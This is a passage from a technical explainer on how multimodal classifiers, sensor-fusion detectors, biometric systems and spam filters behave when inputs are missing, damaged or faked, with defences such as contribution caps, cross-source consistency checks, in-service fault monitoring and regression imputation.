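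Testing a classifier with one sensor missing can't show how sharply its score will fall when more are missing. Mena and colleagues also tested two other methods, SimMLM and DSensD+. SimMLM scored 78.2 with all sensors, 77.9 with one missing, and 42.6 with only one left. DSensD+ scored 79.5, 79.4, and 57.0 under the same conditions. Classifiers trained separately on single sensors averaged 59.1, so the avoidable loss with one sensor left was 16.5 points for SimMLM and 2.1 for DSensD+.

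The plateau also requires sources of similar value. Mena and colleagues' second task was to identify crops from optical satellite images, radar, weather and the shape of the terrain. FullCo scored 79.7 with all four sources and 78.8 with optical images alone. Losing only the optical images lowered the score by 12 points, so the number of remaining sources is a poor predictor of performance here.

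Fill values also affect late fusion. An ordinary late-fusion model that replaced missing crop sources with zeros averaged 31.5 with one source left. Separately trained single-source classifiers averaged 49.1, so at least 17.6 points of the fusion model's loss were avoidable.

### Complete and partial loss

A source can also lose only part of its information. Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) tested both partial and complete loss in *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*. Their classifier chooses which of 64 narrow radio beams a base station should use to reach a moving car. It uses a camera and a lidar at the station and GPS readings from the car.

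Hosseini and colleagues simulated the complete loss of a source by replacing its data with zeros. They simulated partial loss with faults such as blurred images, thinned-out lidar points and a frozen GPS position. They trained one late-fusion model on intact inputs. A second model was trained on intact inputs half the time, one damaged source 20% of the time, one missing source 20% of the time, and one damaged and one missing source in the remaining 10%.

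The second model did better under every fault. Its biggest advantage, 32 percentage points of accuracy, came when the lidar was missing and the camera was blurred. It also outperformed the first model when the damage was more severe than in training, such as blur from a filter 40 pixels wide instead of 7. The test used only 100 consecutive samples from one location, so the second model's 2-point advantage on intact inputs amounts to two samples, though the 32-point advantage is too large to dismiss for that reason.

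Accuracy overstates how much errors matter in this task, since neighbouring beams often work almost as well. On intact inputs, a GPS-only model chose the best beam 45% of the time, but its choices averaged 97% of the best beam's power. The best three-sensor model chose the best beam 50% of the time and averaged 98% of the power. If the camera and lidar failed, a station that switched to the GPS-only model would lose little power on average, although brief outages might not show up in that average.

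#### When text goes missing

In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026) classified short video clips as negative, neutral or positive from the speaker's words, voice and face. Macro-F1 was 0.655 with all three and 0.454 without the words. Always answering "positive" would score 0.22, so voice and face still helped, but they didn't fully make up for the missing words.

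Kong and colleagues also used their core network to estimate the strength of the sentiment on a scale from −3 to 3. Its average error was 0.604 without images, 0.611 without sound and 0.801 without text. With 80% of the text missing, the error was only 0.648, so most of the increase in error came from losing the last 20%.

Part of this plateau is an artefact. Kong and colleagues removed the text features after a language model had processed the whole sentence, so the features of the remaining words still contained traces of the missing ones. In a stricter test, they deleted the words before the model processed the sentence. On validation clips where one or more sources had lost 40% of their content, macro-F1 was 0.639 in the original test and 0.607 in the stricter one. Intact clips scored 0.634, so the missing content would have seemed harmless in the original test alone.

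The network's gate receives the missing share of each source, but it didn't learn to rely less on damaged text. Its average weight on text rose slightly, from 0.531 to 0.548, as the missing share of the text rose from 10% to 90%. Kong and colleagues' full system also includes a separate text classifier whose weight is fixed at $0.8f^2$, where $f$ is the visible share of the words, so the weight falls from 0.8 with all the words visible to 0.2 with half of them and 0 with none. Adding this classifier improved macro-F1 in 19 of 21 tests. In the other two, 60% of the text was missing, so the rule may still give damaged text too much weight.

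### Cameras, lidar and radar

Benchmarks published in 2023 added simulated sensor failures and bad weather to nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 benchmark, MultiCorrupt, tested ten kinds of damage and showed that robustness depends strongly on how a detector fuses its sensors.

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) used these recordings to compare detectors that locate vehicles, pedestrians and other objects from camera and lidar data. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision and recall across all object classes on a scale from 0 to 100.

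| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with sensor dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |

Losing the lidar is far worse than losing the cameras. All seven standard fusion detectors in the comparison, including the top three, scored about zero without lidar. Without cameras, they lost 6 to 13 points.

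Detectors can score well above those zeros using only cameras. One camera-only detector scored 32.6, so of the 66.9 points that BEVFusion-MIT lost when its lidar failed, about 34 reflect lost information and about 33 were avoidable. The avoidable loss is probably larger, since MoME, a bigger model, scored 40.6 with only the cameras. When the cameras fail instead, almost none of the loss is avoidable, because BEVFusion-MIT scores 56.2, nearly the same as the 56.3 of CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector.

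One reason for the collapse is that some detectors need lidar to interpret the images. TransFusion uses lidar to propose where objects might be, then checks those proposals against the images, so without lidar it has nothing to check. Other designs use lidar distances to place image features on a map of the surroundings. Zhang and colleagues' Grace-BEV method adds a second camera pathway that estimates distance from the images alone, and a router that mixes the two pathways. When they tested the finished detector without lidar, it scored 32.8 with the router's learned mix. When they overrode the router, it scored 0.0 with only the lidar-guided pathway, 31.6 with only the second pathway, and 24.1 with an equal mix.

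Sensor dropout alone was a poor remedy. It raised BEVFusion-MIT's score without lidar from 0.0 to 12.1, but lowered the score by 10.8 points with both sensors working and by 12.1 without cameras. Grace-BEV uses the same dropout rates, but its independent camera pathway starts from a detector already trained on images. When Zhang and colleagues skipped that initial training, the score without lidar was only 2.1. The camera pathway evidently has to become useful before it competes with lidar in joint training.

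Detectors built to tolerate sensor failures still lose more accuracy without lidar than without cameras. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also uses sensor dropout, reports a detector that keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

The effect of losing or disturbing radar data depends on what the system has to estimate. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a car that chased another at high speed. Removing lidar clearly increased errors in the other car's estimated position, while removing radar, which measures speed directly, significantly increased errors in its estimated speed. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, 2026) tested five camera-radar systems and found that disturbing the radar data had relatively small effects, especially on object detection.

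### A damaged sensor can be worse than none

A detector that works well when a sensor is missing may still fail when one is damaged. Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a mixture of experts for camera data, lidar data and both together, under both conditions. Their copy scored slightly higher than Zhang and colleagues'.

| Condition | mAP |
|---|---|
| All sensors working | 71.2 |
| No lidar | 42.4 |
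| Lidar reduced to four beams | 54.8 |
| Lidar with crosstalk | 10.8 |
| No cameras | 63.2 |
| Cameras with random (Gaussian) noise | 62.1 |
| Cameras with impulse noise | 61.6 |

Crosstalk is interference that makes a lidar report false points. With crosstalk, MoME scored about a quarter of what it scored with no lidar at all. Thai and colleagues' repair method, which corrects damaged features inside the detector, raised the score only to 16.3, still much lower than with the lidar switched off.

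Crosstalk isn't always so harmful. BEVFusion lost about 1 point to it in published tests, though those tests averaged results over five levels of severity, while Thai and colleagues used only one level. MoME's training included sensor failures, and its router may have learned to recognise missing lidar but not false points. Thai and colleagues don't test this explanation.

MoME also scored 1 to 2 points lower with noisy cameras than with no cameras. Four lidar beams, however, were much better than no lidar, because the remaining points were still correct. Damage that removes data generally seems safer for a detector than damage that adds false data.

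In Zhang and colleagues' weather tests, adding cameras to lidar lowered scores in some conditions and raised them in others. In the second-most severe simulated snow, which damaged both the images and the lidar data, CenterPoint scored 11.9 with lidar alone, while the six standard fusion detectors tested scored between 6.4 and 7.6. In light snow, the same fusion detectors beat CenterPoint by 4 to 5 points. In the darkest night setting, BEVFusion-MIT scored 62.1 with cameras and 56.2 without them. A camera-only detector scored 2.0 in that setting, so even very poor images can help when the lidar works.

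*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports the same problem in systems that label every part of a 3D scene. Fusing a damaged source could give worse results than using one sound sensor, and leading systems lost 5 to 16 points. A model that estimated each source's reliability and gave unreliable images less weight lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, while a strong competitor lost about 5.

### Do more sensors make a system more robust?

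If each sensor fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a system with two sensors has at least one fault about 2% of the time, and a system with 19 sensors has one about 17% of the time. A design that fails whenever any one sensor is missing therefore becomes less reliable with each added sensor. FullCo avoids this because it leaves out missing sensors and depends very little on any one sensor.

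Adding sensors can lower performance even when they all work. On Mena and colleagues' crop data, a method called DML scored 77.8 with optical images alone and 66.5 with all four sources. DML weights every source equally, so three weaker sources can outweigh the best one. FullCo also averages its sources equally but scored 79.7 with all four, so better training can prevent the drop.

In the beam study, the camera alone chose the right beam 47% of the time. Early fusion of camera and lidar did slightly worse, at 46%. Adding GPS raised accuracy to 49%. Late fusion of all three sensors, with extra training for each sensor's branch and for missing sources, reached 50%.

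Adding a sensor can appear to make performance worse because the system then tracks harder cases, which raise the average error. In the racing study, lidar and radar together gave the smallest error in distance along the track. Adding the camera increased the average error because the system could then track cars beyond the lidar's range, where its estimates were less precise. Comparing the sensor combinations on the same set of cars would be fairer.

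The claim holds best when the sources carry overlapping information, the system can leave one out cleanly, and each source's network works without the others. The 19-sensor data meets these conditions. When standard camera-lidar detectors lose lidar, they can't leave it out cleanly and their camera network doesn't work without it, so the camera gives almost no protection against the loss.

### Faults that strike several sensors at once

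Most of these experiments choose missing sources at random, usually independently, but real sensors can fail together because they share a battery, a cable, a computer or the same bad weather. Suppose each of 19 body sensors fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, more than five sensors will be missing in only about one recording in 4,200. But if all 19 send their data through one receiver that fails 1% of the time, that failure alone will remove all of them in one recording in 100, which is about 40 times as often, and the plateau gives no protection against it.

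Some newer benchmarks include faults that affect two sensors at once. *MSC-Bench* (2025) has 16 kinds of driving-sensor faults, including a camera crash combined with lidar crosstalk. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) uses 13, nine of which affect both cameras and lidar. These benchmarks cover combinations that single-sensor tests miss, but researchers chose the combinations, so they don't show how often the faults occur together on the road. Zheng and colleagues leave correlated failures to future work.

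*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light overexposes cameras and saturates lidar at the same time. The driving systems it tested could then miss obstacles or misjudge distances. They tolerated worn or missing lidar beams better, because the cameras could supply some of the lost information.

Sensor fusion can also fail when each sensor works normally. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives software delays and calibration faults as examples. If a lidar is knocked slightly out of position, it still measures its distance to objects accurately, but the system places every object in the wrong spot and can no longer match the objects to the camera images. In the driving-system tests, a shifted or tilted lidar was among the faults most likely to cause safety violations, while a shifted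 or tilted camera rarely caused any.

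## When the feature is faked rather than missing

A classifier that handles a missing feature well can still fail when someone fakes that feature. MoME, the camera-lidar detector, scored about four times as high with no lidar as with a lidar that reported false points. Those points came from accidental interference, but someone who chooses the false value can make it point to the wrong class every time.

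Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, combine medical sources such as X-rays and laboratory results with a formula that shows the difference. Each source $i$ supplies an estimate $\mu_i$ and a precision $t_i$, which is one divided by the variance. A small network also gives each source a reliability weight $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If the estimate before any evidence is 0, with precision $t_0$, the combined estimate is

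$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i r_it_i\mu_i}{t_0+\sum_i r_it_i}$$

Unlike a missing source, a faked source stays in both sums. Suppose a positive result means program A, $t_0$ is 1, and three sources each have a precision of 3, a reliability of 1 and an estimate of 1. The combined estimate is 0.90. If one source goes missing, the combined estimate falls only to 0.86. If someone fakes that source's estimate as −1, it falls to 0.30, and at −3 it falls to −0.30, which gives the wrong label even though the other two sources are right.

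Cutting the faked source's reliability to 0.1 would raise the estimate back to 0.70. But the network calculates each source's reliability weight from that source alone, so a fake that resembles a clean reading from the wrong class would keep its full weight. Even random damage was hard to detect, because the learned weights responded differently from source to source and failed when the damage was severe. In a test of predicting deaths within 48 hours with one of four sources damaged, the method's average AUC was 0.856, slightly below the 0.859 of a mixture of experts.

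Measures of uncertainty have the same weakness. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a system that estimates how uncertain each source is and relies less on uncertain ones. As noise overwhelmed the audio, the system shifted to the text and stayed accurate, while ordinary attention-based fusion fell from 80.3% to 45.3%. Noise makes a source uninformative, which raises its uncertainty, but a good fake looks informative. *When One Modality Sabotages the Others* (2025) uses the term "modality sabotage" for cases where one source is confident, wrong and influential enough to change the final answer. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who uses a good fake causes it deliberately.

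### Three detectors, three rules

Suppose three independent detectors check whether a person is who they claim to be. Each accepts 90% of genuine cases and 5% of false ones. The system can require all three detectors to accept, any one of them, or at least two. The table shows how each rule performs when all the detectors work, when one is dead and always reads "reject", and when an impostor has faked one so that it reads "accept".

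| Rule | Genuine accepted | False accepted | Genuine accepted, one dead | False accepted, one faked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | 72.9% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Any one suffices | 99.9% | 14.3% | 99% | 100% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 81% | 9.75% |

Requiring all three detectors to agree gives the best protection against a fake, since the impostor still has to pass the other two by luck, with a chance of 0.05². But one dead detector makes the system reject everyone. If any one detector is enough, a dead detector has little effect, but a single fake always succeeds. Requiring two of three is a compromise, though one fake still makes false acceptance about 13 times as likely.

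This conflict arises with any number of detectors. Suppose there are $n$ detectors that never make mistakes of their own, and the system requires $k$ acceptances. It can tolerate $n-k$ dead detectors and $k-1$ faked ones. These add up to $n-1$, so raising $k$ by one lets the system tolerate one more faked detector but one fewer dead one.

Adding detectors makes the system better at handling both a dead detector and a faked one. With five of the original detectors, at least three of which must accept, the system accepts 94.8% of genuine cases when one detector is dead and 1.4% of false cases when one detector is faked. This assumes that the detectors are independent and that an impostor can't fake several with the same trick.

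A system that can identify a failed detector can ignore its output. Under the "all must agree" rule, genuine acceptance then recovers from 0% to 81%, but false acceptance rises from 0.01% to 0.25%, the same rate as if an impostor had fooled that detector. An impostor who can break a detector therefore doesn't need to fool it, and breaking one is often easier.

### One faked trait in biometric systems

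A biometric system compares traits such as a person's face or fingerprint with stored records and gives each trait a matching score. Singh, Singh and Ross (2019) point out in *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* that combining traits lets someone with an injured finger use their face instead. They list common ways to combine traits, including majority voting and taking the mean, minimum or maximum score. Accepting a person when the minimum score passes a threshold is the "all must agree" rule, and accepting them when the maximum passes is the "any one suffices" rule.

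The detector table shows why one rule can't maximize both spoofing deterrence and fault tolerance. Many designers believed that an impostor would have to fake every trait, and *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018), a thesis, states that multi-biometric systems "deter spoofing and impart fault tolerance". The thesis advises caution with its own adaptive method, which may stop after checking the first trait. It recommends the method for finding duplicate records, where people have no obvious reason to fake anything.

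Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju showed in 2009 that one faked trait could defeat a system that used several. Two more studies reached similar results in 2010. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) gives error rates for a system that combines a face and a fingerprint.

The experiment used matching scores from 517 people, 80% for training and 20% for testing. The system multiplied the likelihood ratios of the two scores, each the probability of the score for a genuine user divided by its probability for an impostor. The experiment simulated a perfect fake by replacing an impostor's score on one trait with the genuine user's score.

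At the setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, about 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face, and about 70% of impostors with a perfect fake fingerprint. An impostor with a fake fingerprint still had their real face counted against them, but the fingerprint usually outweighed it. This fits the half-of-total condition, under which one trait can decide the result when it holds most of the strength.

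#### Imperfect fakes

All these studies assumed a perfect fake, and none of them made one. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, argue that this assumption is too pessimistic. They collected matching scores for real fakes of several kinds and found that the scores usually fell between those of impostors and genuine users. They model the score of a fake as

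$$s_{\text{fake}} = a\,s_{\text{genuine}} + (1-a)\,s_{\text{impostor}}$$

Here $a$ varies between attempts, from 0 (no better than an ordinary impostor) to 1 (a perfect fake). Its average was 0.40 for the most effective group of fake fingerprints and 0.91 for the most effective group of fake faces. Assuming a perfect fake was therefore far too pessimistic for fingerprints but nearly right for the best fake faces.

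They then tested ten fusion rules on two newer collections of real fakes, with $a$ averaging about a third for both traits. They paired the faces and fingerprints of different people at random and averaged the results over 25 runs. Each rule's threshold rejected 2% of genuine users. This table shows the share of impostors accepted by seven of the rules:

| Fusion rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
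|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum score | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, adjusted for perfect fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio, adjusted for imperfect fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| Support vector machine, adjusted for imperfect fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

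One imperfect fake was enough to get many impostors accepted. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points for fake fingerprints, so small differences between rules mean little. The low acceptance rates for fake faces depend on the quality of the fakes used. When Biggio and colleagues simulated the most effective kind of fake face, the plain likelihood ratio accepted 51.8% of impostors instead of 3.1%.

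The minimum score did worst against fake fingerprints, although it is the "all must agree" rule, which looked safest in the detector table. It looked safe there mostly because its thresholds rejected 27% of genuine users. Suppose instead that we set every rule to accept 98% of genuine cases, using three detectors that each compare a normally distributed score with a threshold. If all must agree, each detector has to accept 99.3% of genuine cases, and therefore about a third of false ones. Without a fake, this rule accepts 3.4% of false cases, compared with 1.1% for two of three. With one feature faked, it accepts 10.6%, hardly better than the 11.8% for two of three.

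The performance of an adjusted rule also depends on the fault model used in training. Rodrigues and colleagues proposed a likelihood ratio that allows for spoofing, and Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, report that it resisted spoofing better than traditional fusion. In the table, the version adjusted for perfect fakes accepted more impostors than the plain ratio, with or without a fake. The version adjusted for imperfect fakes did better than the plain ratio against fake fingerprints and about equally well otherwise.

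### Limiting what one feature can do

The most direct defence is to cap each feature's contribution to the score. In a weighted sum, feature $j$ contributes $w_jx_j$. The cap changes any contribution above $c$ to $c$, and any below $-c$ to $-c$. The true and faked contributions then both lie between $-c$ and $c$, so one fake can move the score by at most $2c$, and $k$ fakes by at most $2kc$. If the score is more than $2kc$ from the threshold, faking any $k$ features cannot change the label.

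A missing feature that contributes zero moves the score by at most $c$, half as much as the worst fake. Suppose five features each contribute $c$ in favour of program A, and the threshold is zero. If four go missing, the score is $c$ and the classifier still chooses A. Two fakes that contribute $-c$ each also reduce the score to $c$, and a third reduces it to $-c$, so the classifier no longer chooses A.

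The cap costs some accuracy because it discards the difference between strong and very strong evidence. In the even classifier from earlier, with five features of strength 0.5 each, an extremely low cap turns the score into a majority vote. The normal distribution gives these accuracies:

| State of the features | No cap | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All intact | 94.3% | 90.7% |
| One missing | 92.1% | 85.5% |
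| One faked as badly as possible | 0% | 75.5% |
| Two faked as badly as possible | 0% | 43.9% |

A higher cap would keep more of the accuracy on intact inputs but let a fake do more damage. The builder has to choose the cap based on how many fakes they expect, and no cap helps once most of the features are faked. The bound applies only when the score is a sum of the features' contributions. If the score depends on the product of two features, they have no separate contributions to cap.

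A cap must be low enough to affect real inputs. The emotion-recognition system limits each source's evidence to 1,000 units, which guarantees mathematically that a small change in the evidence has a limited effect. But no source came near the limit in the tests, so the cap changed nothing. The system's resistance to noise came from the uncertainty estimates. Dekel and colleagues limit each weight, which caps each feature's contribution if the feature has a fixed range.

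#### Even weights in spam and malware filters

Many spam filters use a yes/no feature for each word. Changing one word then moves the score by that word's weight, so the largest weight caps the effect of changing any one word. Suppose a spam email scores 10 above the threshold. If five of its words have weights of 2.5, changing those five is enough to get it through. If no weight exceeds 0.25, the sender must change more than 40 words.

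Kumar and Mehta say an obvious way to make spam and malware classifiers more robust is to avoid putting too much weight on a single feature. One way to do this is to train the classifier with worst-case deletion of features. They also report that Kolcz and Teo found considerable gains from averaging several classifiers. If each classifier is trained on a different random subset of the features, some are trained without the strongest one, so the average spreads its weight more widely.

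Biggio and colleagues compared eight linear classifiers for spam filtering, built with two training methods and four vocabulary sizes. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. All eight did almost equally well on unaltered emails. The researchers then assumed that a spammer knew every weight and could change a limited number of words in each email. As more words were changed, the classifiers' performance declined at very different rates, and every classifier failed completely between 30 and 50 changed words. A logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best throughout.

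The test shows that accuracy on unaltered emails is a poor basis for choosing between filters that spammers will try to evade. It didn't measure how evenly each classifier spread its weights, so we can't conclude that even weights caused the difference.

It makes sense to give more weight to features that are much harder to fake than others, even if they are slightly less informative. A spammer can easily add a harmless word, but someone who alters a malicious program has to keep it working, which limits the features they can change.

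### Checking sources against each other

A cap limits every feature, including the genuine ones. Another approach is to compare the sources with one another, find the faked one, and leave out only that one.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, trained a network to detect when one of three sources is inconsistent with the others. From the sources' features, it estimates four probabilities: that the first, second or third source is inconsistent with the rest, or that all three agree. These probabilities determine how much each of four small fusion networks contributes to the result. One fusion network combines all three sources, and the others each leave out a different one. During training, the researchers corrupted one source at a time.

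The defence was tested on kitchen videos, where the network had to recognise an action, such as opening a drawer, from the images, the motion between frames and the sound. The attacks were small changes to one of these sources, calculated with full knowledge of the network and its defence. The table gives accuracy for a standard network, a network trained on corrupted sources without the consistency check, and the full defence. The last column gives the retrained baseline.

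| Source attacked | Standard | Corrupted sources in training | With consistency check | Retrained without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 30.5% | 31.4% | – |
| Images | 0.0% | 6.6% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Motion | 0.0% | 12.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Sound | 0.0% | 8.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |

An attack on any one source reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero, even though the other two sources could support an accuracy of 22% to 26%. The full defence recovered 77% to 93% of the accuracy those two sources could support, without reducing accuracy on intact videos.

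Averaging the outputs of three separate networks gave no protection either. Yang and colleagues averaged raw scores, which have no upper limit, so one extreme score can outweigh the other two. Averaging probabilities would cap each network's influence. If two networks give the right class a probability of 0.7 and one wrong class 0.1, and the network with the faked input gives that wrong class 1.0, the right class still has the higher average, 0.47 to 0.40.

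The check works best when the sources carry much of the same information. In a driving test with a camera and two kinds of depth map, the network identified the attacked source 94% to 98% of the time. On the kitchen videos, whose sources overlap less, it did so 73% to 89% of the time. Guessing would give 25% in both cases. Attacking one of the driving sources reduced the standard network's average precision for cars from 93.5 to between 1.6 and 14.3. With the defence, average precision stayed between 85.1 and 89.8.

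This kind of check requires at least three sources. With only two, a disagreement can trigger an alarm but doesn't alone show which source is wrong. If someone fakes two of three sources so that they agree, the check may discard the genuine one. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several sources to future work.

#### A check in one direction

Some systems check one source against another but not the reverse. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues attacked one sensor at a time in five camera-radar systems. Object-detection systems commonly use the camera to propose where objects might be, then keep only the radar readings that match. This filters out many false radar readings, but the systems have no similar protection against false images.

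The strongest blurring of the front camera's images lowered the mAP of CRN, one of the object detectors, from 47.3 to about 35. In separate tests of the radar, where CRN started at 57.5, false data did more harm than missing data, but neither did much. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the mAP to 55.9. Adding 50% more points, all false, lowered it to 53.7, and distance errors of 200% in the radar readings lowered it to 53.0.

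The systems that estimate distance were more fragile. The average error of one of them rose from 2.0 to 10.4 under the strongest vertical motion blur, but only to 2.3 under the worst radar errors. These systems therefore resist radar attacks partly because they make little use of radar, so radar can't make up for a failed camera.

### Training against one corrupted source

Training on corrupted inputs helps, but less than combining it with a consistency check. On the kitchen videos, the training alone raised accuracy under attack from zero to between 7% and 12%. But in the driving test, the same training lowered average precision for cars on intact data from 93.5 to 71.4.

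*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that training a model against attacks on one input channel can make it less robust to attacks on the others. The remedy it describes is to include attacks on several channels in training.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found further evidence for this in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*. They separately attacked the internal features of each source in a network that judges sentiment from video, text and sound. The sources differed greatly in how easily an attack changed the answer, and video was the most vulnerable. The obvious plan would be to concentrate the training on video.

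Attacking only video during training worked poorly. The researchers tried it with four standard methods of training on attacked inputs, then tested the networks against a strong attack on all three sources. In three of the four cases, accuracy was lower than when training attacked every source equally. Their own method attacks every source and adds a penalty that reduces the loss function's sensitivity to each one, with the largest effect on the most sensitive sources. It did better than the video-only plan in all four cases, by 0.6 to 16.6 points.

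With the defence, the networks classified 66% to 69% of clips correctly both before and after the attack, compared with none for the undefended network. Accuracy on intact clips stayed at 78% to 79%. But on a task that involved recognising digits from images and sound, the best result under attack was only 11%, and accuracy on intact inputs dropped from 69% to 62%.

A defence can also score well because it suits the particular attack used to test it, so a builder who runs only one test may choose the weaker defence. Under the same attack on sentiment, a variant whose penalty also accounted for feature size scored 73% to 76%, better than the main method. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked the raw inputs instead of the internal features, the variant scored 3% to 30%, while the main method scored 10% to 54%.

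Mathematical guarantees avoid this problem because they cover every attack within a stated limit, including ones that nobody has tried. *Safety in Embodied AI* identifies MMCert as the first method to provide such a guarantee for models with several input sources. The guarantee holds only up to that limit, so the builder still has to decide how much of each source an attacker could change.

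## Noticing a failed feature in service and falling back

Some of the remedies in earlier sections, such as a better fill value or a switch to the retrained baseline, work only if someone knows that a feature has failed. A tester who breaks a feature on purpose knows which one failed and has the right label for every input, but in service the site's operators have only the incoming features and the classifier's scores. They have to infer the fault from those, then decide how to respond.

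### Four checks and what they miss

The simplest check sets a plausible range for each feature, flags any reading outside it and counts how many readings are blank. It detects a logger that has stopped working, or a change of units that makes every recorded gap a thousand times larger. It misses a clock stuck at an ordinary value. It would also have missed the error code in the Google outage described earlier, because −1 was a legal value for that feature.

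A stuck-value check counts identical readings in a row, and the right limit depends on the feature. Two visits in a row with the same mean gap to the last decimal place are already suspicious. But a yes/no feature that is "no" in 90% of visits gives ten straight "no" readings about a third of the time, and only runs of 66 or more have a probability below one in a thousand.

The site can also compare the distribution of recent readings with the training data. Over 100 visits, a feature's average has a standard error of a tenth of a standard deviation, so a shift of half a standard deviation is easy to detect. But if one visit in a hundred has a faked value that is 3 standard deviations off, the average moves by only 0.03 standard deviations.

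This comparison can raise a false alarm. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that identifies smart-home devices from their network traffic. In the first week of service, a Philips lighting hub produced only some of the kinds of traffic it had produced in training. The distributions differed noticeably, but the classifier still recognised the hub almost every time.

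A residual check predicts each feature from the others, using a regression fitted on intact data, and flags a visit when a reading is far from its prediction. This can work when a feature has high "linear imputability", which Friedjungová and colleagues define as the correlation $\rho$ between the feature and its best linear prediction from the others. The typical residual is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the feature's standard deviation. At $\rho=0.95$, a reading that is wrong by one standard deviation misses its prediction by more than three times the typical residual. At $\rho=0.5$, it misses by only 1.2 times the typical residual, which is common even for correct readings.

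On the site with a browser clock, a server log and click height, redundancy makes a faked browser gap much easier to detect. Suppose the slow program fakes its browser gap by drawing a value from the fast program's distribution. In the normal model used earlier, a residual check that predicts the browser gap from the server gap and click height catches 84% of these fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate. Without the server log, the check has to predict the browser gap from click height alone and catches 13%.

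| Check | Missing | Constant | Noisy | Shifted | Spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range and missing rate | Yes | Only outside the range | Only extreme readings | Only large shifts | No |
| Stuck value | Only if the logger writes a fixed value | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | If the spread grows | Yes | Only if many visits are fake |
| Residual | No reading to test | Usually | If the noise exceeds the usual residual | Yes, unless the other features shift too | If the other features are genuine and redundant |

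A good fake passes the range, stuck-value and distribution checks because real programs produce that value too. If the program sending the fake also delays its requests so that the server log agrees with the browser clock, it will usually pass the residual check as well. When the two gaps do disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

The classifier's output is also worth monitoring. In an earlier example, a stuck feature made the classifier label about 99% of visitors as program A. Counting the labels would reveal this problem even if nobody had thought to check the feature.

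### Filling in the value

Once the site knows which feature has failed, it should stop using that feature's reading. The easiest replacement is the feature's mean in the training data. An estimate from the other features is usually better if they predict the missing one well, but it can't add information that they don't already contain.

For a linear predictor, filling by regression matches the retrained baseline exactly, as noted earlier, and the proof is short. Let $x$ be the surviving feature and $z$ the missing one, both centred on zero, and let the best prediction of $y$ from both be $\alpha x+\beta z$. Linear regression estimates $z$ as $\gamma x$, where $\gamma=\mathbb{E}[xz]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, so the prediction becomes $(\alpha+\beta\gamma)x$. Now discard $z$ and fit $y$ to $x$ alone. The error of the two-feature predictor is uncorrelated with $x$, so the best weight is

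$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[xz]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\alpha+\beta\gamma$$

The two predictors are identical. Liu and colleagues show that this holds for any number of features.

#### Optimistic and conservative predictors

Liu and colleagues call this predictor "optimistic" because it has the lowest average error but can do badly when the missing value is extreme. They also define a "conservative" predictor, which has the lowest average error among predictors whose errors are uncorrelated with the missing feature.

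Suppose $y$ equals the missing value $z$, and $x$ is $z$ plus independent noise, both with variance 1. The optimistic predictor is $x/2$. Its expected squared error is $(z^2+1)/4$, which averages 0.5 but is 2.5 at $z=3$. The conservative predictor is $x$, with an expected squared error of 1 for every $z$. The conservative predictor does better when $z$ is more than 1.73 from zero, which happens about 8% of the time if $z$ follows a normal distribution.

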